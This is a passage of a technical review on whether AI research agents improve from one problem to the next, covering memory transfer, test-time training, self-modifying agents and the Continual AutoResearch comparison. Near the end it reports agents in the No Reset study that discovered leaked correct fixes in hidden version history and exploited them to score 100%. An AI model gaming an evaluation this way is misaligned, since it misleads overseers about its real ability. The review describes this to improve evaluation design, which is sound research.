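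Reuse without search sometimes did worse than search. On a measure of acute toxicity, the borrowed program had an average error of 0.547, and 20 steps of search with the same memory reduced it to 0.502. On solubility, the borrowed program did better, with an error of 0.686 compared with 0.722 after search.

When problems differ more, borrowed code can harm the new search. In *Back to the Beginning of Heuristic Design*, Nguyen, Bui and colleagues (2026) compared a search that evolves code with one that evolves written design principles and generates code only to test them. They included the final product of a search on the travelling salesman problem in every prompt of a new search on a vehicle routing problem. One target was open routing, where vehicles don't have to return to the depot. The table shows the gap to the best result in the comparison for this problem at size 500, where lower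 is better.

| Search method | What was carried over | Gap from scratch | Gap with transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary | Code | 12.11% | 25.45% |
| Evolutionary | Principles | 6.70% | 8.46% |
| Tree search | Code | 8.99% | 10.88% |
| Tree search | Principles | 6.92% | 3.57% |

The complete results are less favourable to both code and principles than those above, where principles look much safer. The experiment covers 12 combinations of problem and size, including three where the problem stayed the same and only the type of solver changed. With two search methods, that makes 24 comparisons for each form of transfer. Code helped in 10 and hurt in 14, while principles helped in 9 and hurt in 15. The clearest advantage of principles is that their worst loss was smaller, at 6.6 percentage points compared with 13.3 for code. Searches with borrowed principles usually finished ahead of searches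 with borrowed code, but searching over principles was already better from scratch.

Nguyen and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why principles might generalise better. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1 and a search uses n training instances, together called D. If the search returns a principle K, its expected loss exceeds the best possible by at most

δ + √(I(K; D) / 2n).

I(K; D) is the mutual information between K and D, which measures how much the principle depends on the particular instances. δ is the quality lost because a principle leaves out details of the code. For a search that returns code θ directly, the bound is √(I(θ; D) / 2n), with no δ term.

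With 100 instances, a principle that contains 2 nats of information about the data has a second term of 0.10 in its bound, and code that contains 8 nats has a bound of 0.20. The principle then has the better guarantee if δ is below 0.10. But this bound applies only to new instances of the same problem. On a different problem the principle may be wrong, which fits the 15 cases where it hurt.

In *AlgoEvo* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes an experience card after each evaluation. The card records the problem, the change, the result and the reason, and the agent may attach code. After working on enough tasks of one type, the agent revises a general document of advice for that type.

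Qiu and colleagues twice used cards from a simpler problem on a harder version of it. Cards from a vehicle routing problem reduced the average cost on a version with three linked rules from 10.314 to 9.816. Cards from the travelling salesman problem improved results on a version with two objectives by 4.7%. Neither result is convincing, because the runs varied so much. If each condition had three runs, as in the paper's main experiments, the differences are about 1.2 and 0.1 standard errors. Both routing costs are also well above the 8.860 that AlgoEvo reached in its main experiment, so the test is weak evidence of whether the cards would improve a full search.

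Qiu and colleagues conclude from another experiment that code transfers better than abstract descriptions. Starting from the best program of an earlier run shortened the average tour from 4.961 to 4.808. However, both runs worked on the same task, where an earlier program is naturally a good starting point. The improvement doesn't conflict with the damage borrowed code did on open routing, because the problem had changed there.

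*Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang et al., 2026) compared four memory formats. A coding agent faced tasks from one of six benchmarks and could read only memories from the other five. Without memory, GPT-5 mini solved an average of 52.3% of the tasks within three tries. Raw records of commands and output raised this to 53.4%, extracted workflows to 53.8%, summaries to 54.6% and general insights to 56.0%.

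Raw records lowered the score on two of the six benchmarks. On a set of command-line tasks, it fell from 31.5% to 27.0%. In another case, the agent copied commands from a record about house prices into a task where they didn't work. On the other benchmark, a set of machine learning research tasks called MLGym-Bench, raw records lowered the score from 66.7% to 58.3%, while insights raised it to 75.0%. MLGym-Bench is the closest of the six to automated research, but its score covers only 12 tasks, so each of these differences amounts to a single task.

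The gains came mostly from working habits. A language model sorted the cases in which the agent succeeded only when given insights, and attributed just 5.5% of the benefit to algorithmic strategies. More often, the agent had learned to read the evaluation rules first, make small edits, or write a quick test before submitting. Such habits would help on almost any coding task, which may be why they transferred between benchmarks.

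### Retrieval by similarity or by scope

HASTE retrieves lessons by scope, labeling a competition as text, tables or images and loading the matching folders. A person can easily check what the agent has read, but a lesson from an image competition won't be loaded for a text competition unless the coordinating model has made it global. SEDIMA searches by similarity, so it can connect scheduling with facility location even if no one has defined a category that covers both, but it can also connect problems that only sound alike. DrugSAGE combines the two methods by filtering on task type and metric before it compares descriptions.

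Similarity search can find a lesson that fits the wording of a task but not its requirements. *Memory Transfer Learning* examines tasks that an agent solved without memory but failed with it. Some lessons led the agent to wrong assumptions because the old and new tasks were only superficially similar. Advice about testing sometimes made it rely on its own weak checks and miss part of the specification. In other cases it reused a routine that had worked elsewhere but didn't suit the new task, such as applying a way of writing files in R to a C++ program.

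More elaborate retrieval didn't solve this. On three of the benchmarks, the agent solved 58.4% of tasks without memory and 63.0% with the three most similar insights. It solved 59.8% when a language model chose three insights from 20 candidates, and 60.8% when a model rewrote the insights to suit the task. This is probably because an agent often discovers which lesson it needs only while working, but this one retrieves everything at the start. SEDIMA searches again before each attempt, so its query can include the latest difficulty.

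AlgoEvo goes further and selects cards partly by what is going wrong. It recognises four situations, including a search that has stalled and a single component that holds back the rest. This seems a sensible way to carry lessons between subjects, since a stalled circle packing and a stalled schedule have something in common. But the measured benefit is tiny. Removing the feature raised the cost on the three-rule routing problem by 0.21%, from 9.040 to 9.059, and removing all stored experience raised it by only 0.66%.

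### Whether better choices of experiment moved

| System or test | Learned on | Tested on | What mainly moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEDIMA | Other problems from either benchmark | AlgoTune and ALE-Bench | Programming techniques |
| HASTE | Earlier Kaggle competitions | Competitions it had failed | Facts about which models suit which data |
| ML-Master 2.0 | Earlier machine learning tasks | MLE-bench | Templates and settings, with an unknown share of the gain |
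| DrugSAGE, zero-search mode | 16 small molecular datasets | 17 other molecular datasets | Whole solutions |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Travelling salesman problem | Mostly vehicle routing | Code or design principles, often harmful |
| AlgoEvo | Simpler routing problems | Harder versions of them | Parts of solutions, such as a scoring rule |
| *Memory Transfer Learning* | Other coding benchmarks | One coding benchmark at a time | Working habits |

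A few of the stored lessons concern how to choose or interpret experiments. One global lesson in HASTE is that a score no better than chance usually means a bug in the training code, not a weak model. A researcher who knows this will look for the bug before trying a larger model. HASTE also calculates which design choices produced the widest spread of scores in early tests, and tells the agent to test those choices before committing to one.

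HASTE's success rate for individual changes rose too. The agent kept 42% of the changes it tried when the store had at most 15 lessons, and 85% when it had 50 or more. This increase may not reflect better experimental judgment, because most of the runs with a large store were second attempts at competitions that HASTE had already failed. A change can also succeed because the agent has been told that a certain image model works well, which requires no skill at designing experiments.

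DrugSAGE uses past results to choose experiments in its normal search mode. At step t it picks the model family f with the highest value of

exploit_t(f) + α √(ln(t+1) / n_t(f)) + transfer(f).

The first term reflects the family's best result so far on the new task. The second is an exploration bonus like the one in UCT, where α is a constant and n_t(f) counts the search's visits to the family. The third is a weighted average of the family's results on earlier tasks. It has much the same role as the prior in PUCT, except that it comes from experience with other problems. If two families had equal results on the new task and equal numbers of visits, the one with better results on earlier tasks would be tried first.

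This is a real but narrow improvement in choosing experiments. It applies to model families with a record on earlier tasks, and would not help with a new kind of model or with deciding whether a surprising result deserves a follow-up. HASTE's lessons about bugs and early tests are broader, but the agent loads them together with its technical advice, so its medal counts don't show whether those lessons made a difference.

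## Carrying experience in weights or in the search procedure

A written lesson helps only if the system retrieves it at the right moment. A system can also store experience in the proposer's weights or in the rules of the search, where it affects every later attempt. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, is the classic example of storing experience in weights.

### How AlphaZero turned search into judgment

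Before each move, AlphaZero searches a tree of possible continuations. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) explains that the root of the tree is the current position, so the tree is of no further use once the game is over. The neural network lasts beyond the game. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes its two outputs, which are the expected result from a position, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win, and a probability for each move. The search uses the probabilities to decide which moves to explore, and the expected result to judge a position without playing the game to its end.

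AlphaZero plays against itself and trains its network to predict how the search divided its visits among the moves and who won. Suppose the network gives a knight move a probability of 0.10, but the search spends 60% of its visits on that move. Training then pushes the network's probability toward 0.60. When a similar position comes up in a later game, the network gives the knight move a higher probability before any search has taken place, so the search starts from a better guess.

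AlphaZero learned under unusually good conditions. It started from random weights and overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). It played about 20 million games in those four hours, according to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025). Every game had the same rules, which determined the result beyond dispute. A move that worked once by luck therefore had little influence. Even so, AlphaZero trained separately for chess, shogi and Go, so the judgment it gained from each training run applied to only one game.

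A discovery run is more like a single game of chess. Its evaluator may be as reliable as the rules of chess, but there is no next problem once the team has packed its 26 circles. A family of related problems is closer to AlphaZero's repeated games. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues, 2026) applies OpenEvolve to 51 versions of one problem, which asks for the most ones a grid of a given size can hold without any three rows and three columns having ones at all nine intersections. Each version started from the same basic program, and the proposers' weights never changed. Three of the seven programs that reached a proven optimum had arrived at much the same method, which removes some of the ones at random and greedily puts them back. Bhan and colleagues noticed the pattern and left turning it into a general procedure to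 future work.

### Training on one open problem

TTT-Discover trains its proposer during the run. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) use the open model gpt-oss-120b and repeat the following step 50 times:

1. A PUCT rule picks eight earlier solutions from the archive.
2. The model writes 64 new attempts from each, and the evaluator scores all 512.
3. One training update makes the better attempts more likely. It changes only a small set of added weights, a common way to save memory.

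A run makes 25,600 attempts and costs about $500.

Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score, but a discovery needs only one excellent solution. TTT-Discover therefore gives attempt a, with score R(a), the weight

w(a) = exp(βR(a)) / average of exp(βR) over the attempts from the same starting solution.

The update makes an attempt more likely if its weight is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The best attempt dominates the update more as β increases.

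Suppose four attempts at the circle packing score 2.50, 2.55, 2.60 and 2.63, and β is 20. Their weights are 0.16, 0.44, 1.20 and 2.19. The neutral weight is 1, so the best attempt is 1.19 above it and the second best only 0.20. Training therefore reinforces the best attempt about six times as strongly as the second best. Training on the average score would reinforce it only twice as strongly, because the two attempts are 0.06 and 0.03 above the mean of 2.57. TTT-Discover adjusts β for each starting solution because no single value worked well throughout.

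On a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1955 about overlaps between two sets of numbers, AlphaEvolve had improved the bound from 0.380927 to 0.380924 (lower is better). TTT-Discover reached 0.380876. Taking 25,600 independent samples from the untrained model reached 0.380906, so more than a third of TTT-Discover's improvement over AlphaEvolve was possible without training or an archive. On a related inequality, TTT-Discover did not match AlphaEvolve's best bound.

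A test on TriMul, a routine for graphics processors, separates the effect of the training from that of the archive. The table shows the best program's running time in microseconds.

| | No archive | Archive with PUCT |
|---|---|---|
| Weights fixed | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Weights trained | 5,274 | 1,203 |

The best human program took 1,371 microseconds. Training made almost no difference to the model's time when every attempt started from scratch, but cut it by 42% when attempts could build on earlier ones. This is probably because a model must make some good attempts before it can learn from them, and the archive of earlier attempts supplied starting points for those. The training objective also mattered, since ordinary average-score training with the archive gave a time of 1,986 microseconds, barely better than no training.

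TTT-Discover returns the best solution it finds, not the model with its changed weights. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the model "merely a means towards this end" and say that it is not used afterward. They accept a poor average attempt if one attempt sets a record. A team could save the added weights, but the published method starts each problem from the original model, so the scheduling run would begin without any training from the circle-packing run. If the team did load the circle-packing weights, it would get a model trained to improve a packing by the last few thousandths, which is not obviously better at scheduling.

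### The ThetaEvolve checkpoint on unseen problems

*ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, November 2025), a similar system, did put its trained weights to a second use. It combines a simplified OpenEvolve with reinforcement learning. At each step, the proposer writes 16 new versions of each of 32 programs. Training favours versions that score higher than the others from the same parent. Programs that crash or break the rules get negative scores, as does any copy of a program already in the archive. Wang and colleagues added the penalty for copies partly because training might lead the model to memorise earlier successes, which is a danger for anyone who hopes to find general skill in weights trained on one problem.

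Wang and colleagues used two small models, with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and ran each setting three times. The smaller model's average circle-packing score was 2.350 after 200 steps with training and 2.099 after 600 steps without it. The larger model was already close to the record, and training changed its average only in the fifth decimal place. Their claim that training consistently does better holds for the best scores but not for all the averages. On a problem about matrices with large determinants, the smaller model averaged slightly higher without training, at 0.492 after 300 steps compared with 0.481 after 100 steps with training.

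For the transfer test, they took the best of the smaller model's circle-packing runs and saved its weights at step 150. They then froze this checkpoint and used it as the proposer in new searches:

- **On circle packing again**, it improved faster than the original model had, and faster even than the run with training. Its best score was higher than the original model's but slightly below that of the full training run.
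- **On problems it had not trained on**, its average results were much better than the original model's. They often matched or beat runs that had trained on those very problems. The best results improved only slightly.

The unseen problems were presumably the determinant problem and an inequality about functions, since those were the other two problems on which Wang and colleagues ran the smaller model. The result is direct evidence that weights trained on one open problem can help with another. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model may have learned a transferable ability to evolve programs.

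A more modest explanation is that the model learned to write working code. The training run that supplied the checkpoint reached 2.5225, below the 2.541 scored by the plain grid with one extra circle in the invented case. A model at that level still has basic skills to learn, such as calling a numerical optimiser without crashing, that would help on almost any problem in the same harness.

Wang and colleagues did rule out one simple version of this explanation. When they trained the smaller model only to produce properly formatted, non-repeating edits, its average on the inequality was 1.678, no better than the 1.677 without training (lower is better). Training on real scores gave 1.641. But the formatting reward also counted programs that crashed or gave invalid answers as successes, so the control can't show how much of the gain came from code that simply runs. It also concerns gains on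 the training problem, not the transfer. The transfer test used only one checkpoint, from the best of three runs, so it is unclear how reliably the effect would appear.

### SOAR and the value of many problems

In *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025) trained their system, SOAR, on 400 puzzles from the ARC collection and tested it on 400 others. Each puzzle has a different hidden rule, illustrated by a few pairs of coloured grids, and SOAR has to write a program that applies the rule to a new grid.

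For every puzzle, the model writes 3,000 programs, and SOAR makes another 3,000 attempts to repair the promising ones. It then trains the model on these attempts, including most kinds of failure. Suppose the rule is to turn the largest shape red, and a program turns every shape red. SOAR creates a new puzzle whose examples show every shape turning red, and uses the program as its correct solution. For each original puzzle, it keeps up to 50 of these relabeled examples, half from the most accurate programs and half from the least accurate. With a 14-billion-parameter model, this mixture raised the share of training puzzles solved from 29.3% to 36.5%, compared with 34.7% for training on correct programs alone.

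The results on the 400 test puzzles separate transfer from further training on the test puzzles themselves. The table gives the percentage solved.

| Model | Search without training | Trained on its own attempts | Trained on all models' attempts | After further training on test puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 14.3 | 19.9 | 33.0 | 36.3 |
| Qwen 14B | 19.9 | 24.5 | 39.1 | 42.8 |
| Qwen 32B | 25.3 | 28.0 | 41.1 | 44.4 |
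| Qwen 72B | 25.6 | 34.6 | 39.8 | 44.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 26.3 | 28.5 | 40.1 | 45.5 |

In the middle two columns, the models had trained only on other puzzles, so these gains reflect transfer. Training on a model's own attempts added 2 to 9 percentage points, and training on the pooled attempts of all five models from all training rounds added 14 to 19 in total. The last column includes two rounds of training on attempts at the test puzzles, without their answers, which added only 3 to 5 points more. For the smallest model, some of the gain from pooling presumably comes from learning from the larger models' attempts.

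Variety in the training problems matters because a model trained on only one problem can raise its score by memorising a good solution or a trick that works nowhere else. Memorising 400 solutions would not help with 400 puzzles that follow other rules, so whatever raised the test scores must have been more general. The pooling result is about a different kind of variety, since pooling added more programs for the same 400 puzzles. Pourcel and colleagues did not vary the number of puzzles, which would have tested the effect of problem variety directly. Yuksekgonul and colleagues cite some contrary evidence from earlier work, in which training on a single mathematics problem improved results on others from the same dataset. In such cases the training may mostly bring out an ability that the model already had.

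SOAR comes closest to AlphaZero's conditions, with many problems of one type and a clear test of success. It has been shown to improve at writing and repairing programs for coloured grids, but a fixed rule, not the model, determines which program to repair next.

### A search strategy that changes during the run

EvoX leaves the weights alone and revises the harness. It treats the search strategy, meaning the rules for building each prompt, as a program that a language model can rewrite. After each window of W attempts, usually a tenth of the budget, EvoX scores the strategy by

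J = (s_end − s_start) × log(1 + s_start) / √W.

s_start and s_end are the best scores at the start and end of the window. The logarithm gives more credit for progress from a high score, where gains are usually harder. For example, a gain of 0.05 counts 31% more when the starting score is 0.7 than when it is 0.5. If progress falls below a threshold, a model writes a new strategy using the record of earlier strategies and a statistical summary of the archive.

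*EvoX* illustrates this with a run on a program that must smooth a noisy signal without lagging behind it. The search began by picking programs at random. When it stalled, EvoX tried refining only the best program, which didn't help. From attempt 40, a new strategy combined programs with different strengths, such as a smooth but slow filter and a fast but noisy one, and the score rose by 0.119. Later strategies switched to bolder redesigns (a gain of 0.056) and then to small refinements (0.022). The final score was 34% higher than with random picking throughout.

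This looks more like research judgment than anything in a fixed harness, because the system responds to evidence about which kind of experiment is producing improvements. But it carries nothing over to the next problem. Every run starts with an empty record of strategies, and in the main experiments the first strategy is always random picking. A rule such as "combine programs with different strengths when refinement stalls" isn't specific to signals or circles, so it should be easier to carry over than code. However, the useful strategies differed considerably between problems. The Heilbronn problem gained mostly from small refinements, and circle packing from free changes followed by larger redesigns. A strategy carried over from one to the other could easily waste the first part of the new run.

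### Agents that rewrite themselves

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own code. The system keeps an archive of agents instead of solutions. It picks one agent to produce a modified version of itself, then tests the new agent on programming tasks. The agent's underlying model stays the same, so improvements must come from the surrounding code, such as better tools for editing files. The share of tasks solved on the full Polyglot programming benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

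Editing an agent is programming, so an agent that gets better at programming tasks should also get better at editing itself. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, point out that this overlap disappears outside programming, since an agent that improves at poetry doesn't thereby improve at changing its own code. They also note that the Darwin Gödel Machine doesn't choose what to work on, because a fixed, hand-written procedure uses the test results to produce the instruction for the next change. The agent mainly improves at carrying out such instructions.

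Their successor system makes this step editable too. A hyperagent is a single program that combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which modifies both itself and the task agent. Zhang and colleagues ran it on two tasks at once, predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. They then moved the resulting hyperagents to a third task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems.

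Each meta agent was held fixed while it produced new task agents for 50 rounds. Its skill was measured by how far the best of these beat the starting agent on test problems. The table shows the median gain in grading accuracy over five runs.

| Carried over from the first two tasks | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.000 | 0.000–0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.000–0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550–0.660 |
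| Both | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 |

Agents from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the first two tasks gained nothing on the third. For hyperagents, almost all the benefit came from the meta agent, the part that makes changes, rather than the part that does the task. This result is cleaner than those of most tests of written memory because the transferred meta agent had to produce a grader it had never seen.

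Its size is misleading, though. The starting agents scored zero because they didn't produce answers in the required format, and Zhang and colleagues say the same failure in paper review doesn't mean the underlying model lacks the ability. A meta agent that had learned to check the format first could therefore raise the score a lot with one simple fix. Without any earlier experience, the original hyperagent reached 0.610 when it was free to modify its own meta agent for 200 rounds. Hyperagents with earlier experience reached 0.640, but the difference was not statistically significant. Earlier experience clearly sped up early progress but may not have improved the final score.

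Another run started from ProofAutoGrader, a grader that already worked. After 200 rounds with a transferred meta agent, its accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 0.561 to 0.601. This gain can't come from fixing the format, but showing that it came from experience would require repeating the run with the original meta agent.

### Better code or better choice of experiments

The transferred meta agents had written a tool for tracking scores across generations and a memory for storing conclusions. In one note from the paper-reviewing task, a meta agent observed that generation 55 was the most accurate but rejected too many papers, while generation 64 was better balanced, and proposed combining the two. In a later note, a meta agent attributed a drop in accuracy to an overcorrection in the previous change. These interpretations of experiments led to the next experiments, and the tools that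 produced them could plausibly improve the choice of experiments on any task. The grading test doesn't isolate this effect, because a meta agent also writes the code for its ideas, so a higher score could come from choosing better experiments or from writing better code.

*Evolving in Thought Space* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) separates proposing changes from writing code by giving each job to a different model. It trains a small model of 8 billion parameters that only proposes changes in words, while a much stronger model with fixed weights writes the program. On a problem about packing irregular pieces, training the small model raised the score from 84.85 to 91.89. The coder was the same in both cases, so the gain must come from better proposals. When the small model had to write whole programs itself, it reached only 41.63 after training. On TriMul, trained proposals reduced the running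 time by just 2.5%.

Better proposals on one problem do not show general judgment, because the small model may have learned only a particular packing method or which instructions this coder follows well. Jiang and colleagues tested some finished programs on new cases, but, as with FunSearch's bin-packing programs, such tests measure the program and not the skill of choosing what to try. In the invented case, one could test for general judgment by training the small model on the circles, freezing it, and letting it propose changes to the schedule for the same coder. Comparing it with an untrained copy given the same budget would show whether anything about choosing experiments had carried over.

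## Testing whether experience helps on the next problem

Comparing stateful and reset copies of an agent works for any kind of memory, including notes, code, conversation history and changed weights. Continual AutoResearch, a test published by Qin and colleagues in November 2026, applies this comparison to small machine learning projects, so it probably provides the most direct evidence so far on whether an agent's research improves from one problem to the next.

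### Setting up the comparison

1. Choose a series of problems that share structure but not answers. In one series, the agent has to recover five equations from noisy data. Each equation is new, but all of them look complicated until the agent finds a suitable change of variables, such as measuring from a different centre. The fourth equation lacks a symmetry that was useful earlier, which catches an agent that assumes the symmetry without checking.
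2. Hide familiar names, so that a good first score can't come from recognising a public dataset.
3. Run a stateful and a reset copy through the same series with equal budgets, normally 30 minutes per task.
4. Score every solution on hidden data after the run. During the run, the agent sees only its scores on a separate development set.
5. Repeat the whole comparison, because two runs of the same agent can differ by luck.

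The first task in each series doesn't count toward the result, since neither copy has any experience yet. It is still useful to the tester, because any difference between the copies on that task is noise.

The choice of problems determines what a positive result means. If the series went from 26 circles in a square to 30 circles and then to circles in a triangle, the stateful copy would very likely do better, but this would be little evidence that its experience helps with scheduling jobs. Continual AutoResearch has nine families of three to five tasks each. In some families the tasks are very similar, such as predicting five different labels from one shared table. In others they have little in common, such as datasets on credit risk, software defects and smoking. All the tasks except the equations are prediction problems on tables or time series, so most consecutive tasks differ less than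 packing circles and scheduling jobs do.

### Three kinds of gain

Qin and colleagues put every score on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy stays as it is, and a forecasting error m becomes 1/(1 + m), so an error of 0.60 scores 0.625. Each gain is the stateful result minus the reset result, multiplied by 100 to give points:

- The **first-solution gain** compares the hidden scores of the first valid solutions.
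- The **final gain** compares the hidden scores of the solutions that the agents select at the end.
- The **efficiency gain** compares the average best-so-far score over the whole budget.

The average best-so-far score is

U = (1/B) ∫₀ᴮ b(t) dt.

Here B is the time budget and b(t) is the highest hidden score among the solutions submitted by time t. Before the first valid solution, b(t) is 0. The evaluator draws this curve after the run, so the agent can't use it.

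Suppose the budget is 30 minutes and the two copies submit the following solutions.

| | Reset agent | Stateful agent |
|---|---|---|
| First solution | 0.6 at minute 10 | 0.7 at minute 2 |
| Final solution | 0.8 at minute 20 | 0.8 at minute 15 |
| Area under the curve | 10 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.8 = 14.0 | 13 × 0.7 + 15 × 0.8 = 21.1 |
| Average best-so-far score | 14.0 / 30 = 0.467 | 21.1 / 30 = 0.703 |

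The first-solution gain is 10 points and the efficiency gain is 23.7 points, but the final gain is zero. Most of the efficiency gain comes from submitting a first solution earlier. If the reset agent had submitted its 0.6 solution at minute 2, its average would have risen by 0.16, and the efficiency gain would have been 7.7 points.

### Results for five agents

Qin and colleagues ran five agents using their usual command-line tools, such as Claude Code and Codex. They excluded the first task of each series, which left 32 tasks per agent. The gains in the table are in points, with each family weighted equally.

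| Agent | Final score when reset | First-solution gain | Final gain | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +1.8 | +0.4 | +21.3 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +7.0 | +7.6 | +20.9 |
| Opus 5 | 79.9 | +1.3 | −0.9 | +7.5 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 80.5 | −1.0 | −0.8 | +6.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +3.0 | +0.2 | +3.0 |

Experience made all five agents more efficient. If experience had no effect and the agents were independent, all five would improve by chance about 3% of the time. But only Sonnet 4.6 clearly finished with better solutions. Opus 5 did better with experience on just 34% of tasks.

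The stateful copies' lead shrank steadily during each task. Their best solution was ahead by an average of 24.0 points at a quarter of the budget, 15.7 at the halfway point, 6.5 at three quarters and 1.2 at the end. The lead also shrinks in the invented example. The stateful agent is 70 points ahead at minute 7.5, because the reset agent has no solution yet, and 20 ahead at minute 15. The two are level from minute 20. A reset agent could usually catch up within half an hour, so experience mostly saved time.

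Results from testing GPT-5.6-Sol with 15, 30 and 60 minutes per task fit this explanation. As the time budget increased, the efficiency and final gains shrank while the first-solution gain grew, perhaps because longer tasks gave the stateful copy more experience to carry forward.

Two of the nine task families account for almost nine-tenths of Sonnet's overall final gain. It gained 41.2 points on the equations and 18.5 on one series of energy forecasts, but averaged a gain of 1.2 points across the other seven families. On the equations, its efficiency gain was −2.7, so the stateful copy was not faster, but it ended up with much better equations. This seems to be better evidence of improved research than a quick start would be, although it rests on four tasks with one run of each copy.

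All five agents had a positive final gain on only one family, the varied set with credit risk and smoking. With nine families, there is about a 25% chance that this would happen on at least one by luck.

### Where the head start comes from

Kimi K3 submitted its first valid solution after an average of 9.5 minutes with experience and 18.7 minutes without it. The difference is 31% of the time budget. At a score of about 70, the earlier submission accounts for about 21 points, which is Kimi's entire efficiency gain.

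Qin and colleagues used several controls to separate speed from quality. More submissions would give an agent more chances at a good score, but four of the five stateful copies made fewer valid submissions than their reset counterparts. When Qin and colleagues compared equal numbers of valid solutions, Sonnet kept a gain of 6.5 points, and the other agents ranged from −0.5 to +1.7. Kimi had submitted nearly the same number in both conditions, so the number of submissions can't explain its fall from 21.3 to 1.7. Comparing equal numbers of solutions apparently also removes the effect of time.

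Another control starts each agent's curve at its own first valid solution. The results are similar, with a gain of 6.6 points for Sonnet and between −1.1 and +1.5 points for the others. A stricter version also subtracts the first solution's score, so that only later improvement counts. The gain is then negative for every agent.

This last control penalizes the stateful copies because an agent that starts with a better solution has less room to improve. In the invented example, suppose each curve runs for 20 minutes from the agent's first solution. The reset agent averages 0.700 and the stateful one 0.735, a gain of 3.5 points. Subtracting the first scores leaves averages of 0.100 and 0.035, so the gain becomes −6.5 points, even though the stateful agent did nothing worse. The test therefore found no sign of better search after the first solution, but its negative results don't show that experience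 harms later search.

If experience had improved how the agents chose experiments, a larger share of later submissions should have set a new best score. This share rose from 25% to 35% for Kimi and from 26% to 32% for Sonnet, but fell for the other three agents, including from 44% to 30% for Opus 5. The share also depends on how much room for improvement the first solution left. A direct measure would have the agent choose before it sees any score, as TasteVal does.

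The agents may often have carried over knowledge of how to produce a valid submission at all. For the two agents with the largest efficiency gains, the share of attempts that failed fell from 30.7% to 7.7% (Sonnet) and from 11.4% to 1.8% (Kimi). But for GPT-5.6-Sol it rose from 1.7% to 8.3%.

### Matched, shuffled and absent insight cards

A stateful copy keeps its code, files and conversation history as well as any lessons. To test the lessons alone, Qin and colleagues started every task with a fresh session and passed on only insight cards. An agent writes these cards after its experiments. Each card records a claim, the evidence for it, how confident the agent is, where the claim applies and when it might fail.

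The agent received all the cards from earlier tasks in the same series in the matched condition, cards from an unrelated series in the shuffled condition, and no cards in the third. If matched cards help more than shuffled ones, the content of the lessons matters. If both help equally, the benefit comes from something else, such as general advice or a more careful approach. The random-retrieval control for SEDIMA had the same purpose.

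The cards came from four of the five agents and covered one series on energy systems. The table gives the gains in points.

| Agent | First solution, matched minus shuffled | Efficiency, matched minus shuffled | Final, matched minus shuffled | Final, matched minus none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | +2.6 | −15.5 | +1.0 | +0.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | +3.9 | −27.3 | −3.2 | +0.3 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −2.9 | +25.6 | −0.2 | +14.7 |
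| GPT-5.4 | +5.9 | −0.9 | +0.2 | +5.0 |

Shuffled cards improved Sonnet's final score by 14.9 points, slightly more than matched cards did, so the matched-card gain in the last column is not strong evidence that Sonnet learned from earlier tasks. GPT-5.4 gained 4.8 points from shuffled cards and 5.0 from matched ones.

The shuffled cards were still somewhat relevant, however. In the case that Qin and colleagues describe in detail, the cards came from other forecasting tasks, on weekly health data and daily exchange rates, and some forecasting advice probably applies to all these tasks. The comparison therefore tests whether lessons from closely related tasks help more than lessons from more distant ones. Final scores were no better with the closely related lessons.

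Relevant cards could still help an agent get started. On a solar power task, Codex received matched cards with advice to model the regular daily cycle and then the remaining errors. Codex checked the data, found that the period given in the cards was wrong for this dataset, and replaced it. Its first forecast had an error of 0.545, compared with 1.406 with shuffled cards. By the end, the errors were closer, at 0.413 with matched cards and 0.477 with shuffled cards.

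### Leaked answers and reused code

A stateful agent can learn to cheat. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) ran agents through up to 40 software tasks in one session. They discarded a pilot run because a setup error in the test environment had left the correct fixes in a hidden part of the version history. The agents discovered where to look during the early tasks, and by the third task they were solving 100%. The reset agents never did this, because each reset erased the discovery. Judged by its scores alone, the pilot would have looked like an excellent case of learning from experience.

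Answers can also leak between tasks through the design of a series. In one family of Continual AutoResearch, a column in the data marks which of two regimes each row belongs to, and the agent must work out how each regime affects the label. According to the paper's appendix, the family uses only two sets of prediction rules, one for odd-numbered tasks and one for even-numbered tasks. An agent that worked out the rules in task 1 could therefore reuse them in tasks 3 and 5. Of the nine families, this one has the largest first-solution gain, averaging 9.4 points over the five agents. Some of that gain may come from remembered answers, although the family was meant to reward agents for testing the rules afresh.

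Reused code is a more legitimate source of gains, but it can be mistaken for insight. On a task about electricity transformers, the stateful copy of Sonnet recognised the structure of the previous task and reused the whole forecasting program from it. It refitted the models to the new data and dropped one that no longer worked well. Its first solution had an error of 0.532, already lower than the reset copy's final error of 0.596. This saved a lot of work, and the refitting took some care, but a person could have given the reset agent much the same advantage by copying the file across.

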